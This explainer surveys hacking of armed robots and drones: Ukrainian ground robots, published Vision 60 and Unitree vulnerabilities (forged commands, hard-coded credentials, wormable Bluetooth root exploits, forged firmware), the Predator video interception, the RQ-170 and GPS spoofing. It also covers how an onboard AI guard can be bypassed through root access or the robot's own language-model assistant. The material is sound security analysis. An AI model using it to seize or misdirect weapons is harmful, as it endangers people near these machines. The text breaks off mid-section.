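# Hacking of armed robots, and whether more capable AI protects against a determined attacker

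## What an armed robot is and how it can be taken over

An armed robot is an uncrewed machine that carries a weapon, whether a person or software steers it. The term covers flying drones, ground vehicles on wheels or tracks, and four-legged robot dogs. Each has a computer that accepts commands over some connection, so people other than its owner can try to send it commands. If the robot carries out those commands, they have taken it over.

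Armies are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these machines, often to keep them working when radio links fail rather than to prevent takeover. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes full autonomy as a possible solution if Russia and China find a cheap way to block Starlink, the satellite internet service that connects many Ukrainian ground robots to their operators. Full autonomy puts more software on the weapon and moves the human further from it, so an army considering it would want to know beforehand whether a more capable AI on board makes takeover harder or easier for a skilled and patient attacker.

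### Armed ground robots in 2026

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported an assault by 28 Ukrainian ground robots near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to the count relayed by Defense Express in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (2026), two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight were explosive charges on wheels or tracks, built to drive up to a position and blow up. These numbers come from the side under attack. No Ukrainian infantry took part, as 24 Канал reported in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), and Russian sources said their forces stopped the robots with bombs dropped from the air and with FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera. Axe (2026) also says the Russian drones won, in *Ukraine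 just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. According to these accounts, explosives rather than hacking stopped the robots.

Assaults like this are rare compared with the fleet's everyday work. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Robots at work* (2026), counted 25,143 ground-robot missions in August, 3.3 times the January figure, and classed them all as supply runs or evacuations. Ukrinform, in *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), reported 31,398 missions in October, again only for logistics and evacuation. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, describes the October figure more loosely, saying it "includes" such missions, and adds that the robots also carry out strikes, reconnaissance and mine-laying. If the ministry's classification is right, its totals contain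 no combat missions and can't be used to work out what share of all missions are combat.

The remaining evidence is testimony. Tencore, a Ukrainian maker that has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots (unmanned ground vehicles, or UGVs), said in July that "a very small number" of them fight, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*. In April a source in NC-13, a specialised Ukrainian unit, claimed more than 100 robot attacks in total, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine unit says it has launched over 100 robot attacks*. In September UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* mentioned "dozens" of assault missions, which is hard to reconcile with NC-13's number unless the two figures cover different things. But even several hundred attacks would be less than one per cent of the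 roughly 112,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to August.

Most of these robots are unarmed, but they still matter for security because the same vehicle can be used with or without a weapon. Tencore's TERMIT, for example, can carry cargo or a machine gun. A flaw in the vehicle's computer is likely to be in both versions.

Russia also has ground robots, though the figures are unreliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside a separate Ukrainian General Staff tally of only 3,213 since 2022.

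People still do most of the steering and shooting. In an attack near Dobropillya that Noone describes, human operators controlled three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns, and killed five Russian soldiers. In the summer of 2025, one robot with a machine gun held an intersection for 45 days. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that drones overhead spotted movement and sent the target data to a remote operator. It puts the price of such a robot at $10,000 to $30,000.

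AI has begun to take over the driving. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that a ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. Troops had scanned the route beforehand. Tencore claims that its own product achieved a world first by driving a 17-hour front-line route under AI control, but Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that the company had earlier called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first.

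### The parts, and what an attacker could gain from each

A robot uses sensors such as cameras, thermal imagers, laser scanners and satellite-navigation receivers to determine where it is and what is around it. An attacker can feed these sensors false information without breaking into any software, for example with a fake navigation signal or a decoy target. This lets the attacker influence where the robot goes or what it aims at, even if all the robot's programs are working correctly.

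The onboard computer turns commands into motor movements. It runs an operating system, as a laptop does, and full control of that system, called root access, is the most valuable thing an attacker can gain on the vehicle itself. An attacker with root access can usually copy the stored maps, video and secret keys, and can change or replace the other programs on that computer.

The AI software runs on top of the operating system and may follow a route, pick out people in the camera picture or suggest targets. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that the Ukrainian company DevDroid sells such a system, which combines thermal and other cameras to help operators detect soldiers at longer range. Someone who tampers with this software, or learns which inputs confuse it, could make it overlook a certain kind of vehicle or mistake one thing for another,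 while the rest of the robot would seem to the operator to be working normally.

The datalink is the radio, cable or satellite connection between the robot and its operator. An attacker may listen to this link, block its signal or insert commands. Ukrainian crews use several links, and the Lowy Institute lists radio backups and airborne relays alongside Starlink. Each extra link keeps the robot reachable when another fails, but it also has to be secured against attackers. 24 Канал names fibre-optic control as a remedy for jamming, since the signal travels through a glass fibre instead of the air.

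A person operates the robot from a control station, which may be a computer, tablet or console. The robot accepts commands from this station as genuine. An attacker who infects the station, steals it or logs in with an operator's password can therefore do whatever the operator could, without having to find a flaw in the robot.

Weapon release is the combination of software, wiring and switches that lets the weapon fire. An attacker who takes control of it could fire the weapon against the owner's wishes or, less obviously, stop it from firing when the owner needs it.

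The last point of attack is the servers of the maker and other suppliers, which may distribute software updates, store data or carry the connection. An attacker who gets into an update server could reach a whole fleet, and researchers have found a broadly similar remote-access weakness in a commercial robot dog. Suppliers can also cut off service themselves, without being hacked. In February 2026, as Noone recounts, Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals, and Ukraine has had the advantage in this area since.

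### Five outcomes that people call hacking

News reports use "hacked" for events in which the attacker achieves very different things. The table separates five kinds. Jamming means drowning a radio signal in noise so the receiver cannot pick it out, and spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real.

| Outcome | What the outsider does | What the operator is likely to notice | Who commands the robot afterwards |
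|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the video | Receives the robot's camera picture | Nothing | The operator, as before |
| Jamming | Drowns the datalink or navigation signal in noise | A frozen picture, or commands without effect | Onboard software, or nobody, if the datalink is down |
| Misdirecting by spoofing | Sends, say, a false satellite position | A robot off its course, perhaps with a normal-looking display | The operator or the software, acting on false information |
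| Disabling | Crashes, erases or shuts down the computer | A dead machine | Nobody |
| Takeover | Sends commands that the robot carries out | A robot that disobeys, or nothing until it moves or fires | The outsider |

Specialists also group jamming with takeover. Fornoff's 2018 conference slides on the safety of uncrewed systems list "Enemy jamming or taking control" as a single entry. But jamming needs only a strong enough transmitter in the right place, while takeover normally needs a key, a password or a flaw to exploit. A country that can jam every drone over a front line may still be unable to take control of any of them.

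American policy has moved from the narrow sense to the broad one. In its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense told designers to consider "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which is close to takeover. The 2023 version refers to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which also covers jamming. The annotated edition from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, makes clear that the policy applies to remotely operated armed platforms as well as autonomous ones.

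An attacker may take over only part of a robot, because moving it and firing its weapon may be separate functions with separate safeguards. Fornoff lists loss of control over the vehicle and over its weapons as two different hazards. A designer can give the weapon its own computer, its own secret key and a physical arming switch that a soldier sets by hand before the robot leaves. An attacker who took over only the driving function could then send the robot into a ditch or to the enemy, but could not fire its weapon.

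It is hard to tell from outside how closely real machines follow this pattern. Vehicle and weapon often come from different firms. Rozouvan reports that partner companies supply the remote weapon stations for some Tencore robots and that the Ukrainian army sometimes adds its own. Tencore's co-founder, Roman Tkachenko, said the company sometimes sees videos of its vehicle with a different weapon station from the one it delivered. Separate modules can contain an intruder, provided the weapon's computer does not automatically act on every message from the vehicle's computer. When a unit fits the weapon to the vehicle in a workshop near the front, the vehicle maker may never have tested the combination. For the eight explosive robots near Lyman, the distinction between vehicle and weapon mattered little, because steering such a robot amounts to aiming it once somebody has armed the charge.

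### Keys, permissions, secrecy and antivirus

Authentication is checking that a user is who they claim to be, or that a command came from its supposed sender, usually with a secret. A cash machine does this when it asks for a PIN. A robot can do it by rejecting any command without a code that only the holder of the right key could have computed.

After authentication, authorisation determines what the user may do. A hotel key card opens the guest's room and perhaps the gym, but not the room next door. On a robot, a mechanic's account might allow the mechanic to run diagnostics but not fire the weapon. Authentication and authorisation make up most of what security engineers call access control.

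Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. It keeps eavesdroppers from reading a robot's video and commands, but on its own it does not prove who sent a message. A thief who records the radio signal of an old garage door can open the door by playing the recording back, without decoding it. Designers therefore add a counter or a time stamp to each command so that the robot rejects a repeat.

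Antivirus software looks for malicious programs on a computer and blocks or removes them. It can help protect a control station, which is often an ordinary computer. It does not stop false satellite signals, and it is unlikely to detect an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, because the attacker may not need a malicious program.

All of these measures depend on secrets staying secret, which is hard to ensure in war. A Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions Russian drones and rough terrain keep the robots from reaching their destination four times out of five. The enemy will be able to collect some of those robots, with their computers and possibly their keys still inside.

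### The determined attacker

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the designers meant to prevent. Most criminals on the internet look for known vulnerabilities on as many computers as possible and move on when an attack fails, so being harder to attack than other targets is often enough to stop them. A determined attacker is a skilled person or group with time, money and a specific target, who keeps trying after failures. The standard example is a hostile army or intelligence service. For example, Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Russia is working with China on ways to block Starlink without the expensive, truck-sized jammers that Ukraine keeps destroying.

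An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A defence that stops 99% of attempts has *p* = 0.01, so the chance that it fails at least once is about 63% over 100 attempts and above 99% over 500. Real attempts are not independent. The attacker may learn from a failed attempt and make the next one more likely to work, or the defender may notice it and close the gap. Even so, a defence that stops 99% of attempts can be poor protection for a weapon.

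Blowing up a $20,000 robot with a cheap drone is usually simpler than hacking it. Taking over the robot is worth the effort when it gives the attacker access to the enemy's video and maps, control of a weapon inside enemy lines, or a method that works on every robot of the same model.

### Three roles of AI, and two expectations

AI can play three roles in this contest. As operator, it runs the robot, as in the drives that Mukhina and Katola describe. As defender, it searches the robot's software for vulnerabilities so that engineers can repair them, or watches a network for signs of intrusion. As attacker, it searches the same software for a way in, or devises inputs that will fool the AI on board. A single AI model might serve in all three roles, so better AI does not by itself favour either side. Progress in one role also may not carry over to another. For example, an AI that drives well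 across a cratered field may have no way to check who sent it there.

Some people reasonably expect a smarter machine to notice manipulation and resist it. A simple autopilot follows a false satellite position because it has nothing to compare it with, whereas a robot that recognises its surroundings from a 3D map could detect that the position does not match the landscape. A robot that can finish its route alone is also harder to disrupt by jamming. And an AI with some understanding of its mission might treat an order to turn round and fire on its own unit as a sign that something is wrong, as a sentry would.

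Others expect that a smarter robot will still be a computer with security flaws. On this view, the AI is one program among several, and an attacker with root access can replace it or bypass it by sending commands straight to the motors. More complex software also tends to have more vulnerabilities, and an AI that interprets images or language gives attackers new ways to deceive it. Autonomy may also remove the person who would have noticed the robot behaving oddly.

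The two expectations partly concern different attacks. The hopeful one is most plausible for jamming and spoofing, which target the robot's senses, because better judgement could help there. The sceptical one is most plausible for takeover through the operating system or the control station. They conflict over whether capability (how well an AI performs when nobody interferes) brings robustness (how well it holds up when somebody is trying to make it fail). Protection also depends heavily on where the AI sits in the machine. A more intelligent AI will not stop the weapon from firing if an intruder can overwrite it or if it has no power to veto commands to the weapon.

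## Security flaws in robot dogs: Ghost Robotics Vision 60 and Unitree

Independent researchers have taken robot dogs apart and published what they found, which is unusual for machines that armies arm. Ghost Robotics, an American company, builds the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog for soldiers and security guards. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells much cheaper robots to universities, companies and hobbyists, and several armies have armed those too. Researchers have found ways to take over robots from both makers, in some cases without a password.

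### Rifles on robot dogs

The Vision 60 first appeared with a rifle in October 2021, at an Association of the United States Army trade show. The gun company SWORD made the weapon, called the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle (SPUR). The War Zone's *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs* described it as a 6.5 mm rifle in a module that appeared to have its own sight. Ghost Robotics told the outlet that a human operator fully controls the weapon. The US Air Force was already using unarmed Vision 60s at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida.

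The US Army then began exploring an infantry rifle as a payload for the robot (Roaten, 2023). In 2024 it demonstrated a Vision 60 with a rifle on a small turret at Fort Drum, New York, as a way to shoot down drones. Marine special operations forces were also evaluating rifle-armed Vision 60s, according to The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones*. In September 2024 the Army sent at least one armed robot dog to Saudi Arabia for testing, as officials confirmed in *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024). None of these trials or demonstrations involved combat.

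Unitree promised in 2022, together with Boston Dynamics and four other robotics companies, not to weaponise its robots or help others do so. Armies and arms makers have armed its robots anyway. CNN (2024) described a remotely operated robot dog firing a rifle in a Chinese exercise with Cambodia. The investigative firm Kharon identified Unitree's B1 model in footage of that exercise, and found the logo of the smaller Go2 on a rifle-carrying dog in a Chinese military video from April 2025. Unitree has said it does not sell to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. After Russian media showed a Unitree Go1 with a rocket launcher, the company told the South China Morning Post it could not trace the robot and blamed resellers. US Marines also tested a rocket launcher on a Unitree robot in November 2023.

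In China this has gone beyond exhibitions. Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a 2026 study, finds that Chinese ground forces have been fielding modified Go2 dogs in the Himalayan region since 2024. The modifications may have replaced some of the software in which researchers found flaws, but a civilian robot's flaws can end up in a weapon whether or not its maker agrees to arm it.

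### Six flaws in the Vision 60

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has published two advisories on the Vision 60. Each flaw they describe has a severity score from 0 to 10 and a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The first advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), appeared in October 2025 and covers version 0.27.2 of the robot's software. Its most serious entry, CVE-2025-41108, is that the messages that steer the robot were neither encrypted nor authenticated. An attacker could therefore record and copy the traffic between the operator's tablet and the robot, then send any valid command from another computer, which the robot would treat as its control station. The message format is based on MAVLink, a widely documented protocol, which INCIBE believes makes an attack more likely. Remote connections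 to the robot run over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network, so the attacker might not need to be nearby.

A second flaw, CVE-2025-41110, was that Ghost Robotics had left login details in the Android app that controls the robot. They covered both the robot's Wi-Fi and SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely. The details were encrypted, but that evidently did not protect them, since INCIBE warns that an attacker could use them to gain full control. The third flaw, CVE-2025-41109, requires brief physical access. The robot's network and USB ports have no authentication, so someone could plug in a small Wi-Fi access point, leave, and read the robot's data wirelessly. Its internal programs exchange messages through ROS 2, common robotics software that by default does not check who sent them.

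INCIBE seems to have swapped the ratings of these last two. It scored the app flaw 7.0, assuming the attacker must touch the robot, and the port flaw 8.7, assuming a nearby network connection is enough. The descriptions suggest the reverse. The category codes also look swapped, since the port flaw has the code for hard-coded credentials, which fits the app. Tenable's *CVE-2025-41110* (2025) lists an older-style score of 8.8 for the app flaw, assuming a nearby network. An owner who repaired flaws in order of score might therefore delay fixing the app flaw, the more dangerous of the two.

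The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which summarizes a flaw in a line of codes called a vector. The table explains each part of the vector for CVE-2025-41108, which scored 9.2.

| Code | Meaning | For the Vision 60 |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network | The attacker can be far away |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | There is no built-in defence to get around |
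| AT:P | Attack requirements: present | Some condition must hold first, perhaps that there is traffic to record |
| PR:N | Privileges required: none | The attacker needs no account |
| UI:N | User interaction: none | The attack works without any mistake by the operator |
| VC:H, VI:H, VA:H | High impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system | The attacker can read the robot's data, change what it does and deny its use to the owner |
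| SC:N, SI:N, SA:N | No impact on other systems | The score counts no harm beyond the robot itself |

The last row rates the effect on other systems as none, and a rifle mount with its own computer would count as another system. The 9.2 therefore describes how easily and completely someone could take over the robot itself, and it would be the same whether the robot carried a camera or a gun.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July, describes three more flaws, found in version 5.5.0 of the app. It credits three researchers, two of whom had also worked on the first set. CVE-2026-12989 lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi open its administration page without logging in. From there an intruder can watch the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and press the emergency stop. CVE-2026-12990 lets a person with an altered copy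 of the app join a session the real operator has already started. This intruder can see the live video and partly control the robot, while the operator stays connected and notices nothing.

CVE-2026-12991 is the most worrying of the three for a soldier. The messages between operator and robot contain no cryptographic proof of who sent them or whether someone has changed them, so an attacker on the local network can intercept and alter them. The attacker can also disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

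All three flaws require the attacker to be on the robot's local network, which makes them harder to exploit than the worst flaw of 2025. Still, nine months after the first advisory, researchers again reported that the robot accepted commands without checking who had sent them, which looks more like a recurring design problem than an isolated mistake.

INCIBE reported no fix in either advisory. On 4 December 2026, Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) also reported no fix for the July flaws, but it relied on INCIBE's page, so it is not independent confirmation. Ghost Robotics may have repaired robots for military customers without announcing it. INCIBE lists no known exploitation of any of the six flaws.

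### Could an intruder fire the rifle?

INCIBE mentions no weapon in either advisory, so neither is evidence that anyone has fired one through these flaws. Whether an attacker could do so depends on how commands reach the rifle, which the public descriptions of SPUR don't specify.

Some details suggest that the gun's controls are separate from the robot's. SWORD Defense Systems' *SWORD Defense Launches Cutting-Edge Technology* (2021) presents SPUR as a family of remote-operated weapons for air, ground, sea and fixed platforms, and a product meant for so many platforms can't depend much on the electronics of one robot dog. SPUR also has its own functions, and Soldier Systems' *AUSA 21* describes how an operator can load, fire, clear and make the gun safe from a distance. But a mount can have its own electronics and still receive its orders through the robot's radio. The War Zone thought operators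 would probably aim and fire with a tablet app like those Air Force crews already used with unarmed Vision 60s. Army video from Fort Drum also appears to show people controlling a gun from tablet-like devices, though that gun was on a different mount. A tablet can also connect to the gun and the robot through separate radios.

If the rifle has its own link and secret key, an intruder who exploited the flaws INCIBE reported could not send it commands, but could still turn a rifle fixed to the robot by turning the robot's body. If the mount instead plugs into one of the robot's network ports and takes its orders over the internal network, where programs accept each other's messages by default, a forged firing command might work as well as a forged walking command. An army buying such a robot should ask for the wiring diagram before it evaluates the targeting software.

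### UniPwn and UniBLEed

The Unitree attacks go further because they can spread from one robot to another. Security researchers call a flaw wormable if a compromised machine can use it to compromise another without human help.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the first of these, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affects the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Owners set up the robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and the robot is supposed to accept settings only from an authenticated user. But Unitree had built the same encryption keys into its robots, and Makris had already published them in July. The only other check was a fixed word that was the same for every user. An attacker who passed that check could enter code in place of a Wi-Fi network's name or password, and the robot would run it with root access, as IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree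 Robots* (2025) explains.

The researchers called UniPwn wormable because an infected robot can search for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and attack them in the same way. The example code they published only restarted a robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a hackers' group that issues CVE numbers, describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker near a hostage scene takes over a police robot and then walks it towards others. Bluetooth has a short range, so the worm can reach more distant robots only if an infected robot moves closer to them.

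The researchers first wrote to Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company replied in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped answering. Nine days after publication, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found the flaw still there. Makris had also tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but got no answer.

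The researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed the second attack, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It targets the G1 EDU, which costs about $20,000 and is a humanoid rather than a robot dog. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree models have the same flaws. Laflamme found two ways to gain root access. One was through the robot's chatbot service, which saved uploaded files without properly checking their destination.

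The other began over Bluetooth, and it shows how sound encryption can fail when keys are given out carelessly. Each robot had its own secret key, an improvement on the design UniPwn exploited. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted copy, which only Unitree's servers could decrypt. But the servers did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi settings, where a memory error let him run his own commands as root. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that the attack is wormable because a compromised G1 can run it on the next G1 in range.

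Laflamme tested the spread between robots with two robots in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the attack spreads from robot to robot "and so on indefinitely". The test shows that one robot can infect another. For the attack to keep spreading, each infected robot would have to infect more than one other, on average, before somebody switched it off. That depends on how close together the robots are and how quickly their owners react, and nobody has published a measurement of that average. OODA Loop reports that a compromised robot infected another that was offline at the GEEKCon hacking event in Shanghai in 2025, but that was also a single jump.

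Unitree responded much better this time. In July 2026 its servers began to check who owned a robot before releasing the key, which stopped Laflamme's published attack on every G1 at once, without owners having to install anything. Unitree also paid him a reward of at least $5,000. The errors inside the robot took longer to fix. Modern Robotics reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which is said to block the attack, though Laflamme has not checked it himself. Unitree can't fix UniPwn by changing its servers, because the keys and the faulty check are in every robot.

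### Can a smart robot spot a forged command?

If an attacker records the command "walk forward" as it is sent to the Vision 60 described in the first advisory, and sends it again later, the copy contains exactly the same bits as the original. Even a far more capable AI on board could not tell the two apart from the message alone.

The AI has only context left to judge the order by. It can compare how likely its own operator is to send such an order at this moment with how likely an attacker is to send it. The odds that the command is forged equal the odds before it arrived, multiplied by how many times more likely an attacker is than the operator to send it in this situation.

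An example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose one command in 10,000 is forged, and the robot receives an order that an attacker would be 100 times more likely to give than the real operator. The chance that the order is forged is still only about 1%, so a robot that refused such orders would be disobeying its own operator 99 times out of 100. If the order is to turn round and shoot at the robot's own unit, an attacker might be 100,000 times more likely to give it, and the chance of forgery rises to about 91%. A capable AI would be right to refuse that order, but it would need to recognise its own side and know what the mission was. A more advanced AI may well do both better than a simple one.

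More capable AI can therefore protect against crude attacks, but a determined attacker can choose orders that fit the situation. Using the flaw that lets an intruder watch the live video unnoticed, the attacker could first learn what a normal patrol looks like. An order to wait behind a wall for ten minutes would then hardly seem strange, and it might be enough for the attacker's purpose.

Two kinds of command make the problem worse. One is the emergency stop, which an intruder could trigger through CVE-2026-12989. A stop command is plausible at any time, and an armed robot should not ignore one because it suspects a trick. The other is permission to fire. On the rifle-armed dogs that US Marines tested, software finds possible targets and a human must approve each engagement, according to Warrior Maven. If the link that carries this approval lacked authentication, the AI would see nothing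 unusual in a forged approval, because it would arrive when expected and concern a target the AI had proposed.

The robot could ask the operator to confirm. That helps if the answer comes over a channel the attacker does not control, such as a second radio with its own key. If it comes over the same unprotected link, an attacker between the robot and the operator can forge it.

Authentication solves this part of the problem and requires very little intelligence. If every command must carry a 128-bit code computed with a secret key, a guess succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. The Unitree G1's radio remote lacked such a code. According to heise online's *39C3*, it also had no encryption, and the main obstacle was a two-byte value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. In December 2025, researchers from the security company Darknavy showed that they could try values until one worked.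 Unitree told them that it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware.

Some commercial robot dogs already have better protection. In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, Sabouri (2026) reviewed 130 publications and judged that protections for the communication link are in use in the field, while defences against deceiving the robot's sensors or its operator are still largely experimental. Boston Dynamics' Spot has separate cryptographic keys for each robot, whereas Unitree's robots have had credentials that worked across the fleet. Sabouri relied on public documents, so some makers' security may be better or worse than it appears.

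Authentication doesn't stop an enemy who captures an unlocked tablet or finds login details in an app, because that enemy can send commands with valid codes. The robot can then detect the attack only by noticing that its operator seems to be behaving strangely. This is where a capable AI would be most useful. It could reasonably pause and ask for a second person's approval before firing, which would catch some attackers if the AI had trustworthy information about its surroundings and could prevent the weapon from firing.

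### Root access and the AI above it

An attacker with root access can stop the AI, feed it false camera images, or leave it running and send other commands to the motors, so the attacker does not need to persuade it to cooperate.

In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) reports watching a Darknavy researcher take over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao Xuangan, a colleague of the researcher, said the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Laflamme lists other possible attacks on the G1, including replacing its image-recognition models, planting a hidden weakness in them and switching off collision detection.

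An intruder might also keep access for a long time. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that Unitree robots cannot distinguish the maker's firmware from a forgery, because the keys that protect an update are available to anyone who examines one. Someone with access to a robot could overwrite its whole operating system, including any AI that runs on it, and leave a back door that survives later updates. AHA! knew of no public method for inserting forged firmware into the normal update process without the owner noticing, so for now an attacker first needs another way in, which UniPwn would have provided.

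None of these robots had an advanced AI guarding the rest of the system, so the demonstrations don't show whether one could catch an intruder before they gained root access. In UniPwn, the attack arrived as a Wi-Fi name containing program code, which an AI that inspected incoming settings would probably flag as suspicious. A few lines of ordinary code that reject the characters used in the attack would also catch it, but AHA! points out that Unitree had left these out. An AI guard would be more useful against flaws that nobody has thought of yet. However, it would also give attackers another program to target. Darknavy's team gained root access through the G1's own voice assistant, which runs on a language model.

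Speed also limits what the AI can check. According to Sabouri, a robot dog corrects its balance between 100 and 1,000 times a second. A large model might have time to check an order to walk to the gate, but it is unlikely to review every motor command needed to carry it out.

If the AI runs on a second computer, root access to the first no longer gives an intruder control of it, but this alone is not enough. Laflamme gained root access to the computer that runs the G1's movement, and an AI elsewhere in the robot might have detected the strange walking without being able to stop it. To protect a rifle, the AI would have to run on the weapon's own computer, with a camera whose images the walking computer cannot falsify and a trigger circuit that stays open until the AI authorizes the shot. Most of that protection would come from the separate wiring, and a soldier's key switch in the same circuit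 would provide much of the same protection. The AI would add a judgement about whether each shot makes sense, but the intruder could still walk the robot and its rifle over to the enemy.

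## Intercepted, misdirected and seized drones, from Iran to Ukraine

The researchers who hacked robot dogs had physical access to the robots and as much time as they needed. Armies and insurgents have been attacking drones in wartime since at least 2008, under much worse conditions, and most have fallen well short of taking control of them.

### Predator video in Iraq

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop contained video from American Predator drones. The following July they found more on other militants' laptops. The militants had used programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost as little as $25.95, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software* (2009). SkyGrabber's Russian developers wrote it to capture music, videos and other files that people were downloading from the internet. AFP's *US fixed drones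 hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) reported that one of them said he had no idea it could pick up drone video.

The militants needed only the right receiver and software, because some of the drones sent their video unencrypted and anyone in range can pick up a radio signal. *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds* (Mark, 2009) reports that the Pentagon confirmed the interceptions, but officials said there was no proof that the militants had altered any drone's flight. Receiving a signal is much easier than sending commands that a drone will accept. Even so, militants who can watch a drone's video can tell whether its crew has found them.

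The US military had known about the weakness all along. According to IEEE Spectrum's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, it left the video unencrypted because encryption would have raised the price and delayed deployment, and because widely used encryption systems did not fit the Predator's proprietary communications equipment. The Pentagon also assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit the weakness. But the militants didn't need the skill to invent the attack, because somebody else had already written the software and they only had to buy it. By 2009 the weakness had also become harder to fix because, according to AFP, adding encryption meant upgrading several components of a decade-old system.

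### Iran and the RQ-170

In December 2011, Iranian state television showed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA had lost over Iran. How Iran got it is still disputed.

The best-known explanation comes from one anonymous Iranian engineer, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link to its operators, which put it on autopilot, and then sent false satellite-navigation signals. The autopilot therefore landed the drone in north-eastern Iran, at what its computer had calculated was its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer blamed damage to the drone's underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places. The damage is consistent with this account, but any other rough landing could also have caused it.

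US officials blamed a malfunction. The Air Force denied the Iranian claim and said it knew the cause, but would not give details, according to SecurityWeek. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, who also doubted the claim, noted that one unnamed US official had called it "ludicrous".

A technical objection to the Iranian claim carries more weight than the official denials. The Global Positioning System (GPS) sends open signals for civilians and encrypted ones for the US military. Nobody without the secret key can generate a convincing military signal, and a CIA drone should have been using the military signals. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, found the claim not credible for this reason, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from his research group.

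Iran might have got around the encryption by jamming the military GPS signals and spoofing the civilian ones. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, mention this conjecture but still call Iran's claims "highly questionable". The method could have worked if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signal, but no public evidence shows that they had. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic-warfare specialist, told The Christian Science Monitor that altering a drone's course through its GPS was "certainly possible". Other GPS specialists thought the technique feasible but would not bet on it, according to Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*. Their caution still seems right, because showing the drone on television proved that Iran had it but didn't establish how Iran had brought it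 down.

### How satellite spoofing works

Each GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. It has four unknowns to solve for, namely its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. The equation for satellite *i* is

ρᵢ = |**x** − **s**ᵢ| + *c*·*b*

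where ρᵢ is the measured distance, **x** the receiver's position, **s**ᵢ the satellite's position, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. An error of one millionth of a second in a single signal changes that distance by about 300 metres. A spoofer chooses a false **x** and sends signals timed so that all the equations agree on it.

The Texas team described how to do this without an obvious jump in the drone's position:

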